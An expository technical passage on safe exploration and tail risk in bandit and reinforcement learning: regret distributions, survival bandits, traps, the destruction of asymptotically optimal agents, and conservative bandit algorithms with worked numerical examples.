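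An algorithm's regret can have a light tail if the algorithm only needs to achieve the best worst-case rate, √T up to logarithmic factors. For one such algorithm, the probability that regret exceeds x is at most about e^(−x/√(KT)), ignoring constants and logarithms. It achieves this by exploring more than UCB1 at the start of the run and less towards the end.

Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2023), in *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits*, then worked out the full range in between. They studied algorithms with regret of order T^α in the worst case and T^β on any fixed problem, where α is at least 1/2 and β is at most α. If the algorithm knows T, the lowest achievable probability of losing a constant fraction of T on a fixed problem is about e^(−T^β). The table gives these quantities for a million rounds, without constants and logarithms.

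| β | Regret on a fixed problem | Best possible chance of losing a constant fraction of T |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | logarithmic | a power of 1/T |
| 1/4 | 32 | e⁻³² |
| 1/2 | 1,000 | e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ |

The lower limit comes from another comparison of two problems. If an algorithm's average regret is low when an arm is inferior, it must stop trying that arm after few trials. It will then stop just as soon when the arm is the best one but starts badly. Simchi-Levi and colleagues prove that the probability of a large loss in one problem is at least e^(−cR), where R is the average regret in the other problem and c is a constant. If regret is logarithmic in T, the probability of a large loss therefore can't fall faster than a power of T.

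Their algorithm for a known horizon plays all remaining arms in turn and permanently drops any arm that looks clearly worse than another. The radius for an arm with n trials is the smaller of

(T/K)^α √(ln T) / n and √(T^β ln T / n),

with each quantity multiplied by a constant that the user can choose. Suppose there are two arms, a million rounds, α = β = 1/2 and both constants equal 1. After one trial the radius is about 118, compared with 5.3 for the standard formula √(2 ln T / n), so one terrible reward can't eliminate an arm. After 250,000 trials it becomes narrower than the standard one.

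That protection adds a lot of regret early in the run. If the observed averages equal the true ones, the algorithm needs about 53,000 trials of each arm to drop one with a gap of 0.1. Its regret is about 5,300, compared with 276 for an optimized algorithm. With a gap of 1, it needs about 5,300 trials of each arm, so its regret is again about 5,300, compared with about 28. In a drug trial, that would mean giving 5,300 patients a treatment that never works to guard against an error that would otherwise happen less than once in 100,000 trials. The best reason to accept the extra regret is doubt about the reward model. When β is above zero, the regret rates hold at any noise level, so misjudging the variance changes only constant factors.

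An algorithm that doesn't know T can't do as well on a fixed problem. The lowest probability it can achieve for a regret above x is about e^(−x^β) instead of e^(−T^β). With β = 1/2 and a million rounds, the exponent for a regret of 10,000 is −100 instead of −1,000. Such an algorithm behaves the same in its first 10,000 or so rounds whether the run ends there or continues, and any loss in those rounds stays in the total.

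### What high-probability bounds add

Some theorems bound regret in all but a small fraction δ of runs, rather than on average. For UCB with a suitable confidence radius, Simchi-Levi and colleagues give the standard result that, with probability at least 1 − δ, regret is at most of order √(KT ln(T/δ)). With ten arms, a million rounds and δ = 0.01, this is about 13,600, ignoring the constant factor. A bound on the average limits single runs only weakly, through Markov's inequality. For example, an average of 276 allows up to 1 percent of runs to reach 27,600.

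The bound does not limit losses in the excluded runs. In a million deployments with δ = 0.01, up to 10,000 could lose any amount that the problem allows. Reducing δ to one in a million raises the bound only to about 16,600, but it also makes the learner explore more in every run, because the algorithm uses δ to calculate the confidence radius and a smaller δ makes the radius wider. For the same reason, the user has to set δ before the run.

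The user would not have to make this choice if an algorithm's bound held for every δ simultaneously. The 2022 design has such a bound, of order √(KT) · ln(T/δ)/√(ln T), which is about 15,700 for δ = 0.01 and about 23,500 for δ = 0.000001. Lattimore and Szepesvári asked in their textbook whether one algorithm could achieve √(KT) · ln(1/δ) for every δ, and the design partly answers their question. EXP3-IX already had a similar guarantee for rewards within a known range, even when an adversary chooses them.

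These probabilities are only as reliable as the assumptions behind them. If the designer has underestimated the variance or overlooked correlations, far more than a fraction δ of runs can exceed the bound. A high-probability bound, like a bound on average regret, allows all the permitted losses to come at the start of the run.

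## Single losses that no later reward repays

Most regret bounds assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no single mistake matters much in a long run. Real losses can be far larger, and some end the run or permanently reduce what the learner can earn.

### Larger losses and unknown ranges

If the loss in a single round can be as large as B, a designer can divide all rewards by B, apply the usual theorems, and multiply the resulting bounds by B to return to the original units. A worst-case bound of order √(KT) then becomes B√(KT). This still grows as √T, so regret counts as sublinear whether B is 10 or 10 billion.

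A large B also slows learning, because it makes small differences between arms harder to detect. For two arms with a gap of 0.1, UCB1's logarithmic bound becomes about 8B² ln T / 0.1. The bound is uninformative until about round 7,000 if B is 1, and until about round 150 million if B is 100.

This calculation requires the designer to know the range of the rewards. Given the range, UCB1 has logarithmic regret on each fixed problem and roughly √T regret in the worst case. *Adaptation to the Range in K-Armed Bandits* (Hadiji and Stoltz, 2020) proves that no learner can achieve both without knowing the range. Suppose such a learner's worst-case regret is at most Φ(T) times the width of the range, where Φ(T)/T goes to zero. Then its regret on every fixed problem with an inferior arm must eventually be at least of order T/Φ(T). A learner with a √T guarantee in the worst case therefore has regret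 of order √T even on easy problems.

The proof adds a rare, large reward to an inferior arm. In a run of a million rounds, suppose an arm with a gap of 0.1 had a 0.8 percent chance per play of giving a reward 25 above its usual average. Its average would rise by 0.2, which would make it the best arm. After 50 plays, there would still be a 67 percent chance that the learner had never seen the large reward. A learner who knew that such a reward was impossible could rule it out, but one who doesn't know the range of rewards has to keep playing the arm to find out.

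Hadiji and Stoltz also give an algorithm that reaches the √T rate without knowing the range. For two arms and a million rounds, its regret is at most about 11,900 times the width of the range. The average loss per round is therefore at most about 1.2 percent of the range, but the user doesn't know how large that is in absolute terms. If the range turns out to be a million wide, that limit is nearly 12,000 per round.

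The obstacle in this theorem is that the learner doesn't know the highest possible reward. Honda and Takemura showed in 2015 that a learner who does know it can achieve logarithmic regret even when rewards have no lower limit. An unknown worst loss therefore needn't change how fast regret grows, although the user needs to know that loss to judge whether the regret is tolerable.

### Committing or abstaining

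When losses have no limit, a single trial can lose more than the rest of the run can earn. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies a learner that in each round sees an input x, a list of n numbers describing the situation, and chooses whether to abstain or commit. Abstaining always earns 0. Committing means following an existing policy, which earns at most 1 on average but can lose any amount. A self-driving car, for example, might stay parked or follow its driving policy.

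In the model, inputs near the origin are familiar and the existing policy works well on them. The distance ‖x‖ from the origin measures how unfamiliar an input is. Committing has a positive average reward at the origin, and that average changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs, so at distance d from the origin it is never below −Ld. When the learner abstains, it doesn't learn what committing would have earned. Regret compares the learner with a policy that makes the better choice for every input.

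Some assumption of this kind is necessary. If one action has unlimited gains and another has unlimited losses, a learner that cannot tell them apart beforehand can only guess.

The first of two impossibility theorems concerns learners that commit in the first round, whatever the input. Suppose committing earns 1 − L‖x‖, and the inputs come from a distribution with an infinite average distance from the origin. Abstaining in the first round would earn 0, so the expected regret of committing is at least

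L · E‖x‖ − 1 = ∞.

The average loss can be infinite even if most inputs are close. Suppose the chance that an input lies farther away than d is 1/d, for every d above 1, and let L = 1. Half of all first inputs are within distance 2, where committing loses at most 1. One in a thousand is beyond distance 1,000, where committing loses more than 999. Each tenfold increase in distance makes inputs ten times rarer and losses about ten times larger, so each increase adds about the same amount to the average, which therefore grows without limit.

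The same argument works if the learner commits in the first round with some fixed probability, or abstains for a fixed number of rounds first. It also covers any algorithm that explores without considering how unfamiliar the input is, as UCB1 does when it tries every arm once. The infinite average distance is an idealisation, since real sensors have a limited range. If the average is finite, the expected loss is too, but it can still come mainly from inputs so rare that a short test would miss them.

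The second theorem shows that no algorithm, however cautious, can guarantee sublinear regret if every input lies at distance T from the origin. The proof uses a fair coin to choose between two reward functions. Committing always earns 1 under the first function and 1 − L‖x‖ under the second, which is 1 − LT at this distance.

Until the learner first commits, it has no evidence about which function applies, so it behaves the same way in both cases. If it ever commits, it has an even chance of losing LT − 1, so its expected regret is at least (LT − 1)/2. If it never commits, it has an even chance of missing a reward of 1 in every round, so its expected regret is T/2. Overall expected regret is therefore at least the smaller of these amounts, both of which grow in proportion to T. With L = 1 and a million rounds, it is at least about 500,000.

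In the break-even calculation for the untested action, the possible loss was fixed, so a long enough run justified the trial. Here the possible loss grows as fast as the possible gain, but only because the inputs move farther away as T increases. Liaw and Plaut show that sublinear regret is possible for any fixed distribution of inputs.

### A cautious algorithm and its price

The algorithm draws a ball of radius ln T around the origin and divides it into cubes with side length T^(−1/(n+2)). It abstains on every input outside these cubes. For each cube, it records the average reward from committing there, then adds a confidence radius and an allowance for variation within the cube. It commits in a cube until this sum is negative, which means committing there is almost certainly harmful, and abstains in that cube from then on.

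The algorithm's caution depends only on distance. Inside the ball, it always commits the first time an input falls in a given cube. With one-dimensional inputs, a million rounds and L = 1, the ball extends 13.8 in each direction and contains about 2,760 cubes, which are intervals in this case. If committing earns 1 − |x|, it does harm wherever |x| > 1. If inputs eventually fall in every interval, first visits to the harmful ones alone lose about 16,000.

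No single trial in this example loses more than about 13 on average. But the radius of the ball doesn't depend on L, so with L = 1,000 a single trial could lose nearly 14,000. The radius also grows with the horizon. In a run of a billion rounds it is 20.7, so the algorithm tests inputs that it would not test in a run of a million.

Leaving out constants, the expected regret is at most

(L + σ²) · T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1) + T · P(‖x‖ ≥ ln T),

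where σ measures the noise in the rewards. The first term covers learning inside the ball, and the second covers rewards that the algorithm misses by abstaining on distant inputs. When the chance of an input beyond d is 1/d, for example, the second term is about 72,000 in a million rounds.

The first term depends heavily on the number of dimensions. A learner that always abstains has a regret of at most T, so the bound does not guarantee any improvement over abstaining until it falls below T. The table shows when this happens if L + σ² = 1 and the second term is zero.

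| Dimensions of the input | Growth rate, without logarithms | Bound falls below T after about |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T^(2/3) | 24 million rounds |
| 2 | T^(3/4) | 9 × 10¹⁹ rounds |
| 3 | T^(4/5) | 10³⁹ rounds |

A camera image has thousands of dimensions, so the bound is not useful for a learner that takes raw images as input. Liaw and Plaut point out that the rate approaches T as the number of dimensions grows, a standard difficulty for learners that assume only that similar inputs have similar rewards. They also note that their algorithm does not use the evidence that a result in one cube provides about neighbouring cubes.

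The algorithm requires T, L and σ as inputs. The doubling trick can remove the need to know T in advance, but L is harder to obtain, and the safety argument depends on it. On a road, a slight change in conditions can turn a safe manoeuvre into a crash. The reward then either drops so steeply that L is very large or drops discontinuously, in which case no finite L exists.

Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that errors in their model are irreparable only relative to a fixed horizon T. A loss of T in one round makes regret linear for that run but would be negligible in a much longer one. They suggest other models, such as MDPs with traps, for errors that are catastrophic at any horizon.

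### Running out of budget

A loss can also be irreparable because it ends the run. In a *survival bandit problem*, the learner starts with a budget b, and every reward, positive or negative, changes it. Riou, Honda and Sugiyama (2022), in *The Survival Bandit Problem*, define the *time of ruin* as the first round t in which

b + X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₜ ≤ 0,

where Xₛ is the reward in round s. If this never happens, the time of ruin is infinite. Play stops at ruin, and the learner earns nothing in the remaining rounds. An investor who runs out of money is in this position, and so is a clinical trial that an ethics committee will stop if results become too poor.

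Unlike a fixed loss, ruin costs more in a longer run, because the learner forfeits more future reward.

A hypothetical trial has 1,000 patients and two treatments. Treatment A makes 60 percent of patients better and the rest worse, while B makes 40 percent better and the rest worse. Each patient who improves counts as +1 and each who gets worse as −1. The committee stops the trial once patients who got worse outnumber those who improved by 10, so the budget is 10.

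A doctor who follows the T^(2/3) rule for explore-first tests the treatments on 100 patients, alternating between A and B. Good and bad results are equally likely overall, but in about 31 percent of such trials the budget runs out by chance alone before the test ends. If the doctor gives B to the first 50 patients and A to the next 50, the budget runs out during B's turn in about 64 percent of trials. In an ordinary bandit problem, the order would not affect the regret of the test.

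A doctor who knew that A was better and always prescribed it would face little risk. For rewards of −1, 0 and 1, the probability that a single arm ever exhausts a whole-number budget b is

(P(−1) / P(+1))^b,

or 1 if losses are at least as likely as gains. For treatment A, this gives (0.4/0.6)¹⁰, or 1.7 percent.

### What a survival bandit algorithm can achieve

Riou and colleagues prove that sublinear regret is impossible in survival bandits. For any policy, there are reward distributions for which another policy earns more by an amount proportional to the number of rounds, T. The proof uses only the first round, when the learner has no data and at least one of the K arms has at most a 1/K chance of being picked. If that arm is the best one, the learner probably starts with an inferior arm, which increases its risk of ruin.

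One such play can have a large effect. With the same two treatments, a budget of 3 and a million rounds, a player who always plays A survives with probability 1 − (2/3)³, or 70.4 percent. A player who plays B once and then always plays A survives with probability 65.4 percent. Because A earns 0.2 per round on average, this difference of about 5 percentage points reduces the expected total reward by about 9,900. In an ordinary bandit problem, the same play would add 0.4 to the regret.

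If the learner doesn't know which treatment is better, it picks the wrong one first with probability at least one half in one of the two possible arrangements. Its expected regret in that arrangement is at least about 4,900, even if it plays perfectly from the second round on. In a run ten times as long, this regret would be about ten times as large.

The learner can still limit its risk of ruin by dividing the budget among the arms and playing each arm only while its share lasts. Ruin then requires every arm to exhaust its share. If A and B get 5 each, B will certainly exhaust its share if the learner keeps playing it, and A will do so with probability (2/3)⁵, so the probability of ruin is 13 percent. This is much higher than the 1.7 percent for a doctor who knows which treatment is better, but less than half the risk of the alternating test. For rewards of −1, 0 and 1, Riou and colleagues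 prove that any policy with a lower probability of ruin than this policy on some problem must have a higher probability on another.

Even if the learner survives, dividing the budget can reduce its reward, because a good arm may exhaust its small share through bad luck and the learner may then use an inferior arm for the rest of the run. Riou and colleagues' final algorithm, EXPLOIT-UCB-DOUBLE, therefore increases the shares as the total reward grows. In runs without ruin, its average reward per round approaches that of the best arm. With a setting that depends on T, no other policy can do at least as well on every problem and also earn more on some problem by an amount proportional to T. The proof covers only rewards of −1, 0 and 1, but they conjecture that the result also holds for other rewards between −1 and 1.

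The arm with the highest average reward can be a dangerous one to play first. In one simulation, the best of three arms earned 0.1 per round on average but often lost 1. Another arm earned only 0.05 on average but rarely lost anything. With an initial budget of 9, the probability of ruin would be about 13 percent from always playing the first arm and about 0.2 percent from always playing the second. A good policy would build up its budget with the second arm and then switch to the first.

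In 200 simulated runs of 20,000 rounds on this problem, Thompson sampling ended in ruin 30 percent of the time, UCB 10 percent and EXPLOIT-UCB-DOUBLE 4.5 percent. The last two figures represent only 20 and 9 ruined runs, so the exact difference between them is uncertain. Thompson sampling did much worse than both, despite its low long-run regret in ordinary bandit problems.

In *Survival Multiarmed Bandits with Bootstrapping Methods*, Veroutis and Godin (2024) tested algorithms with normally distributed rewards, which have no lower limit. They chose the reward distributions so that the budget usually stayed close to zero. Over 500 rounds, UCB survived in 19.5 percent of runs. Their own algorithms estimate the risk of ruin by resampling the rewards seen so far, then subtract a penalty for that risk. With large penalties, these algorithms survived in about 75 percent of runs.

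These algorithms also ended with more than twice UCB's average budget, because a learner that survives can keep earning. Even with the penalty set to zero, one of them survived in 35 percent of runs, since its estimates already accounted for the reward it would lose if ruined. These results come from a single simulated environment, and Veroutis and Godin do not prove a regret bound.

### Why standard theory rules out traps

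In an MDP, a learner can enter a trap, a state from which it can never again reach good reward, even though the run continues. For example, a robot that breaks its arm might keep receiving commands and rewards for years without being able to do its job.

Liaw and Plaut note that theorists usually exclude irreparable damage by one of two assumptions. Some assume that the process restarts after every episode, which limits the damage from any mistake to one episode. Others assume that the learner can get from any state to any other, and so can always recover. If the environment contains a trap, its diameter is infinite, so a regret bound that grows with the diameter, such as UCRL2's, guarantees nothing.

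No algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret in every environment where a mistake can be permanent. Suppose a learner must choose between two identical doors. One leads to a reward of 1 in every round, the other leads to a reward of 0, and the learner can't go back. It has no information before it chooses, so for at least one arrangement of the doors it picks the wrong one with probability at least one half. In that arrangement, its expected regret over T rounds is at least T/2. The learner discovers a wrong choice after one round, but can't use that knowledge to reduce its later losses.

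Restarts are realistic in a simulator, where a crashed car reappears at the start of the road. If a designer moves the same algorithm to a real car, the assumption behind the regret bound no longer holds, but the algorithm will still explore as if each crash could affect at most one episode.

### Why an agent that tries everything gets destroyed

Traps make sublinear regret impossible in general. A weaker goal, *asymptotic optimality*, requires only that the learner eventually does as well as it can from wherever it is. Cohen and colleagues prove that pursuing even this goal can be fatal.

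The agents in this analysis receive rewards between 0 and 1 and discount future rewards. The *value* of a policy is its expected discounted future reward, scaled so that the maximum is 1. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate, the gap between the best value available from its current position and the value of its own policy goes to zero with probability 1. These environments need not restart, and their rules can change over time.

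The theorem also requires the "No Heaven" assumption, which is that no sequence of actions in the agent's true environment leads to a value approaching 1. Such a value would mean near-maximal reward more or less forever. Maximal rewards can still occur infinitely often, as long as they don't dominate the agent's future.

The first step of the proof is that an asymptotically optimal agent must try everything. Suppose a robot has pulled a lever nine times with poor results and never pulls it again, although it keeps getting the chance. A second environment could be identical except that the tenth pull brings maximal reward forever. The robot can't distinguish the two without pulling the lever again, so it behaves the same way in both. In the second environment, a value of 1 is available whenever the robot could pull the lever, but the robot's value stays below 1 by a margin, so it isn't asymptotically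 optimal there.

The same reasoning applies to the hundredth pull, the millionth, and any sequence of actions that a program could specify, starting from any recognisable situation that keeps recurring. The agent must try each such sequence infinitely often.

Suppose each attempt at one of these sequences has at least an ε chance of destroying the agent. The probability of surviving n separate attempts is then at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.001, this bound is 37 percent after 1,000 attempts and less than 0.005 percent after 10,000. The agent can avoid destruction forever only if the opportunities stop. Cohen and colleagues conclude that with probability 1, the agent either gets destroyed or permanently loses the ability to cause its own destruction. They call the second outcome incapacitation.

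A weaker kind of asymptotic optimality requires only that the gap vanish on average over time. An agent that meets only this standard can ignore opportunities that become very rare. The theorem still applies to it if destruction remains accessible in situations that make up a fixed share of its time.

### How strong the assumptions are

The proof depends mainly on the requirement that the agent do well in every computable environment. The agent must therefore take seriously the possibility that nine bad results don't predict the tenth. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent whose designer excludes such environments in advance, but excluding them requires prior knowledge, and if the designer is wrong, the agent may miss something valuable. The No Heaven assumption matters less in practice, because Cohen and colleagues report that their conclusion holds without it for all known asymptotically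 optimal agents.

"Incapacitated" also covers more than its usual meaning. A chess program counts as incapacitated because it has no way of destroying itself, so it satisfies the theorem without being harmed. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the word doesn't suit such cases, but argue that an advanced agent in the real world could lose the ability to destroy itself only by losing much of its general power to act. This is plausible for a robot that moves around freely, but less so for one with well-designed physical safeguards.

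The theorem also gives no time scale. The agent might explore a dangerous action so rarely that a real deployment would end long before any destruction occurred. The theorem therefore shows that this kind of exploration eventually leads to destruction, but not how likely that is in the first million rounds.

An agent can avoid such a loss by giving up asymptotic optimality. A Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to different environments and maximises expected discounted reward, so it may decide that further exploration isn't worthwhile. In an example by Cohen and colleagues, one action always earns 0.5. Another has a 50 percent chance of earning 0 forever, and otherwise earns 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action immediately is worthwhile, because a policy that includes this trial has a value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for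 never trying it.

If the second action fails at step 100, the probability that it will ever yield a reward falls to about 1 percent. Another trial is then worth at most about 0.46, so the agent stops exploring and may miss a permanent improvement. Cohen and colleagues also propose an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor.

### Low regret inside a trap

An agent in a trap can still be asymptotically optimal. Asymptotic optimality compares the agent with the best policy from its current position, and no policy does better from inside the trap. Sublinear regret is a stronger requirement because it compares the agent with what was possible from the beginning.

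Suppose an agent earns 0.9 per round by following the best policy. At the end of round 1,000 it makes one fatal choice, and from then on every action earns 0.1.

| Rounds | Agent's reward per round | Shortfall per round, compared from the start | Shortfall per round, compared from the current state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 0.9 | 0 | 0, except for the fatal choice |
| 1,001 to 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 |

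Regret after a million rounds is 799,200 when measured from the start. Some published measures, including the γ-regret for discounted problems, instead calculate regret from the agent's current state, so only the fatal choice counts against the agent.

If the agent was still making ordinary mistakes before it entered the trap, the measured shortfall drops to zero once it is inside, because no action there is worse than any other. On a graph, this looks like an agent that has finished learning. An evaluator can also miss the loss by running the comparison policy only from states the agent visited, since most of those states lie inside the trap. To measure the loss, the evaluator must start the comparison policy where the agent started and estimate what it would have earned outside the trap, though an agent caught early may have collected very little data for that estimate.

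## Capping early losses with a known baseline

A learning algorithm often replaces something that already works, such as a standard treatment or a company's current website. The designer can limit early losses by making the learner fall back on that existing option whenever another trial might push total reward too low. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) develops this idea for bandit problems. Its example is a company that wants to test new versions of its website but can't afford to be more than 10 percent below its current revenue at any point.

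In their model, one arm is the *default*, with a known average reward μ₀, and there are K alternatives. After every round t, the learner must satisfy

μ(1) + μ(2) + … + μ(t) ≥ (1 − α) · μ₀ · t,

where μ(s) is the average reward of the arm it played in round s, and α is the fraction of the default's reward that it may give up. The constraint uses average rewards, so ordinary bad luck doesn't count as a violation.

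### Building a budget

The *budget* is the left side of this inequality minus the right side, and the learner must keep it from going negative. Suppose α = 0.1 and μ₀ = 0.5, so the learner has to average at least 0.45 per round. Each play of the default adds 0.05 to the budget. If average rewards lie between 0 and 1, each play of an untested arm lowers the budget by at most 0.45. Nine plays of the default are therefore enough to offset one trial.

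The algorithm that Wu and colleagues propose, Conservative UCB, repeats four steps in every round.

1. It calculates an upper and a lower confidence limit for each alternative, by adding a confidence radius to the observed average and subtracting it. The lower limit can't go below 0. For the default, both limits equal μ₀.
2. It picks the arm with the highest upper limit as a candidate, as UCB1 does.
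3. It calculates a pessimistic budget for the case in which it plays the candidate, counting every play of an alternative, including this one, at that arm's lower limit.
4. If this budget is zero or more, it plays the candidate. Otherwise it plays the default.

In the example, the algorithm plays the default for nine rounds and tries an alternative in the tenth. The real budget never goes negative if all the confidence limits are correct, and they are with probability at least 1 − δ.

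### Saving up first or as needed

A simpler method, BudgetFirst, plays the default until the budget can cover the worst-case regret of an ordinary UCB algorithm, then runs that algorithm without further checks. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that regret is √(KT), so the opening phase lasts √(KT)/(αμ₀) rounds. With four alternatives and a million rounds, BudgetFirst plays the default for 40,000 rounds before trying any alternative.

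Conservative UCB saves up only for the next trial. Wu and colleagues prove that its regret is at most of order

√(KTL) + KL/(αμ₀),

where L grows with the logarithm of T. For BudgetFirst, the worst-case guarantee is √(KT) *multiplied* by 1/(αμ₀), again up to logarithms. In the example, the constraint makes BudgetFirst's guarantee twenty times worse, while it adds only about 80 to the 2,000 for Conservative UCB.

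They also prove that some of this extra regret is unavoidable. For any algorithm that satisfies the constraint on average, there is a problem on which its regret is at least the larger of K/(51.5αμ₀) and √(KT)/7.2, as long as μ₀ isn't too close to 0 or 1. With four alternatives, a million rounds and α = 0.1, these are 1.6 and 279, so the constraint hardly affects the lower bound. With α = 0.0001, the first rises to about 1,550 and the second doesn't change. The lower bound holds even if the learner only has to meet the constraint in the last round, so relaxing it in earlier rounds can't improve the worst-case rate.

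Wu and colleagues ran simulations with a default that earned 0.5 on average, one better arm at 0.6 and three worse ones at 0.4, and averaged each result over about 4,000 runs. At 10,000 rounds, Conservative UCB's regret rose as α approached zero. With α fixed at 0.1, its regret came close to ordinary UCB's in long runs. A version that had to estimate the default's mean, μ₀, did only slightly worse. Unbalanced MOSS, which is guaranteed to meet the constraint only at the end of the run, had low regret but violated the constraint in early rounds.

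For the problem in those simulations, their more detailed theorem bounds regret by about 360L + 21, and five sixths of this comes from the extra plays of the default. With δ = 1/T and the simpler of their two confidence radii, this bound adds no information until about round 245,000, because until then the constraint alone guarantees a smaller regret, of at most 0.15 per round.

### Why the algorithm is more cautious than it needs to be

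Conservative UCB credits an alternative's plays with zero reward until the alternative's lower confidence limit rises above zero. In the simulated problem, with δ = 1/10,000 and the simpler radius, this takes about 142 plays of the best arm if the observed averages equal the true ones. By then, the algorithm has also played the three worse arms about 74 times each. It has offset each of these 364 trials with nine plays of the default, so about 3,640 rounds have passed.

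The trials in this phase earn 0.48 per round on average, above the required 0.45, so they don't need plays of the default to offset them. The algorithm can't yet confirm this from its data, so it plays the default roughly 3,280 times, which adds about 328 to the regret.

Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues identified this problem in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) by simulating an "oracle" version of the algorithm that knew its exact budget. The oracle's regret was almost the same as ordinary UCB's, while Conservative UCB's was much higher. Most of the extra regret therefore came from the pessimistic estimate of the budget, and very little from the constraint itself.

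The revised algorithm estimates its past performance from the total reward it has received, minus an allowance for luck. This is often more accurate than adding up a separate pessimistic estimate for each arm. If the arm with the highest upper limit is too risky, the algorithm also looks for another promising arm that the budget can cover before it resorts to the default.

To test these changes, they generated 70 problems with ten arms each, used the fourth-best arm as the default and set α to 0.05. On the problem where the new algorithm helped least, the better estimate alone reduced regret over a million rounds by 43 percent, the new choice of arms alone by 12 percent, and both together by more than 51 percent. They could not prove a better growth rate for regret, and little improvement is possible in the worst case because Conservative UCB already matches the lower bound to within a logarithmic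 factor.

### One terrible trial

The constraint limits the cumulative shortfall, but places no separate limit on the harm from a single action. Suppose one arm has an average reward of −100, and the designer knows that such arms are possible and has replaced the lower limit of 0 with −100. After N plays of the default, the learner may try the arm once if

0.5N − 100 ≥ 0.45(N + 1),

which is true from N = 2,009. The budget treats 2,009 ordinary successes of the default as payment for one disaster.

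| α | Share of the default's reward guaranteed | Default plays that fund a trial worth 0 | Default plays that fund a trial worth −100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 1 | 401 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 9 | 2,009 |
| 0.01 | 99% | 99 | 20,099 |

A stricter constraint only delays the trial. The largest loss the budget can cover also grows as the run gets longer. After a million plays of the default with α = 0.1, the learner could lose about 50,000 in one round without violating the constraint.

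The result is worse if the designer wrongly assumes that no average reward is below 0. Conservative UCB can then try the arm in round ten, which lowers the real budget to −100. Restoring the budget would take 2,000 plays of the default. But the algorithm would count the trial as a reward of 0, so it would keep testing other arms every tenth round.

### Constraints on the reward actually received

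A guarantee about average rewards may not be enough for a company that needs actual income to pay its debts. Du, Wang and Huang (2021), in *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems*, therefore require the total reward received to stay above (1 − α)μ₀t in every round, with certainty. Their method, GenCB, can turn any standard bandit algorithm into a conservative one. Before each round, it checks whether the constraint would still hold if that round's reward were zero. If so, the standard algorithm chooses an arm. Otherwise, GenCB plays the default.

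GenCB can explore sooner because it counts successes immediately. If the first trial in the example succeeds in round ten, the budget rises from 0.45 to 1, which is enough for two more trials even if both fail. After a reward of −100, GenCB would play the default for the next 2,009 rounds, but it would not have prevented the loss.

Du and colleagues prove that the constraint adds only a constant to the expected regret, regardless of how long the algorithm runs. In their simulations, with 24 to 144 alternatives, standard algorithms fell below the required reward early on, but GenCB did not. GenCB also played the default less often than earlier conservative algorithms and had lower regret.

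Certainty requires strong assumptions, however. No reward can be below 0, and the default must always give the same reward, or at least one within a known range above zero. A bank deposit meets this condition, but a drug that cures half of its patients does not, because the first patient might not be cured. Total reward would then be below the required level even if the doctor never experimented.

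Du and colleagues also extend the constraint to variability by scoring each arm as ρ times its average reward minus the variance of its rewards. A smaller ρ gives variance more weight. Their theorem requires ρ to be above 2/(αμ₀), which is 40 in the example. Rewards between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 0.25, so variance lowers an arm's score by no more than a 0.00625 drop in its average reward would. The guarantee therefore covers only users who care very little about variability.

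### Different people, different defaults

The best choice often depends on the person, and so does the existing option. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) describes each action by a list of d numbers, which can include facts about the current user. An action's average reward is a weighted sum of these numbers, and the learner has to find the weights. The baseline is now a policy, which may choose a different action each time.

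Their algorithm keeps every set of weights consistent with its data. It takes the most promising action only if the constraint would hold for all of these sets, and otherwise follows the baseline. Since all actions share the same weights, trying one action also provides information about the others.

Kazerouni and colleagues prove that the learner follows the baseline in only a limited number of rounds, however long the run. The limit can be very large because it includes a factor of 114d², which is more than a million when d = 100, multiplied by other factors that are usually larger than 1. They also ran a simulation with 100 actions and d = 4, using the tenth-best action as the baseline. The standard algorithm violated the constraint in many of the first 1,000 rounds, especially when α was small, while the conservative version never did.

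### Checking the constraint less often

In some settings the constraint has to hold only at regular checkpoints, such as a manager's weekly performance review. Garcelon and colleagues study this case in their bandit paper. Between checkpoints, the learner may try an arm if playing the default for the rest of the interval would still restore the budget by the next checkpoint.

This relaxation can bring back heavy early losses. If the learner in the example has to meet the constraint only every 1,000 rounds, it may spend the first 100 rounds on trials that all fail and then play the default for the other 900. If it had to meet the constraint every round, it could fail at most ten times in the first 100 rounds.

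In exchange, the learner finds good arms sooner. Garcelon and colleagues prove that the extra regret can disappear from their bound if the intervals are long enough. In their simulations of 20,000 rounds, longer intervals brought regret closer to that of ordinary UCB. Ordinary UCB explored heavily at first, and its budget fell well below zero. The same happened to its counterpart for problems with weights, for example in an experiment with real joke ratings, where the checkpoint version's budget also fell below zero early on. The budget never fell below zero in the versions that checked every round.

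### Conservative exploration with states

In an MDP, the learner can't always recover by returning to the baseline, because its earlier actions may have left it in a worse state. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) considers several ways to define the constraint for this setting.

The strictest version would require the learner's actual total reward to be at least 1 − α times the baseline's actual total reward after every step. No algorithm can guarantee this, even one that follows the best policy from the start. Suppose that at each step the best policy earns 1 with probability 0.6 and the baseline earns 1 with probability 0.5, and that they otherwise earn 0. If their outcomes are independent, there is a 20 percent chance that the best policy earns 0 at the first step when the baseline would have earned 1. To allow for luck, the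 constraint would need a margin that grows with the square root of the number of steps.

Garcelon and colleagues take the sequence of policies the learner has actually used and calculate the reward it would earn on average from the initial state. With high probability, this must be at least 1 − α times the baseline's expected reward after every step. Comparing long-run averages would also avoid the problem of luck, but it would ignore what happens before a policy settles into its usual pattern. Averaging over everything the learning algorithm might have done is impractical because the learner observes only one run.

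The CUCRL2 algorithm starts from the optimistic policy that UCRL2 would choose. It then pessimistically estimates how well its past policies and the new one perform. If this estimate satisfies the constraint, it runs the new policy for a while. Otherwise, it runs the baseline. It can't evaluate a policy that might run indefinitely, so it limits each run to at most one step longer than the previous one.

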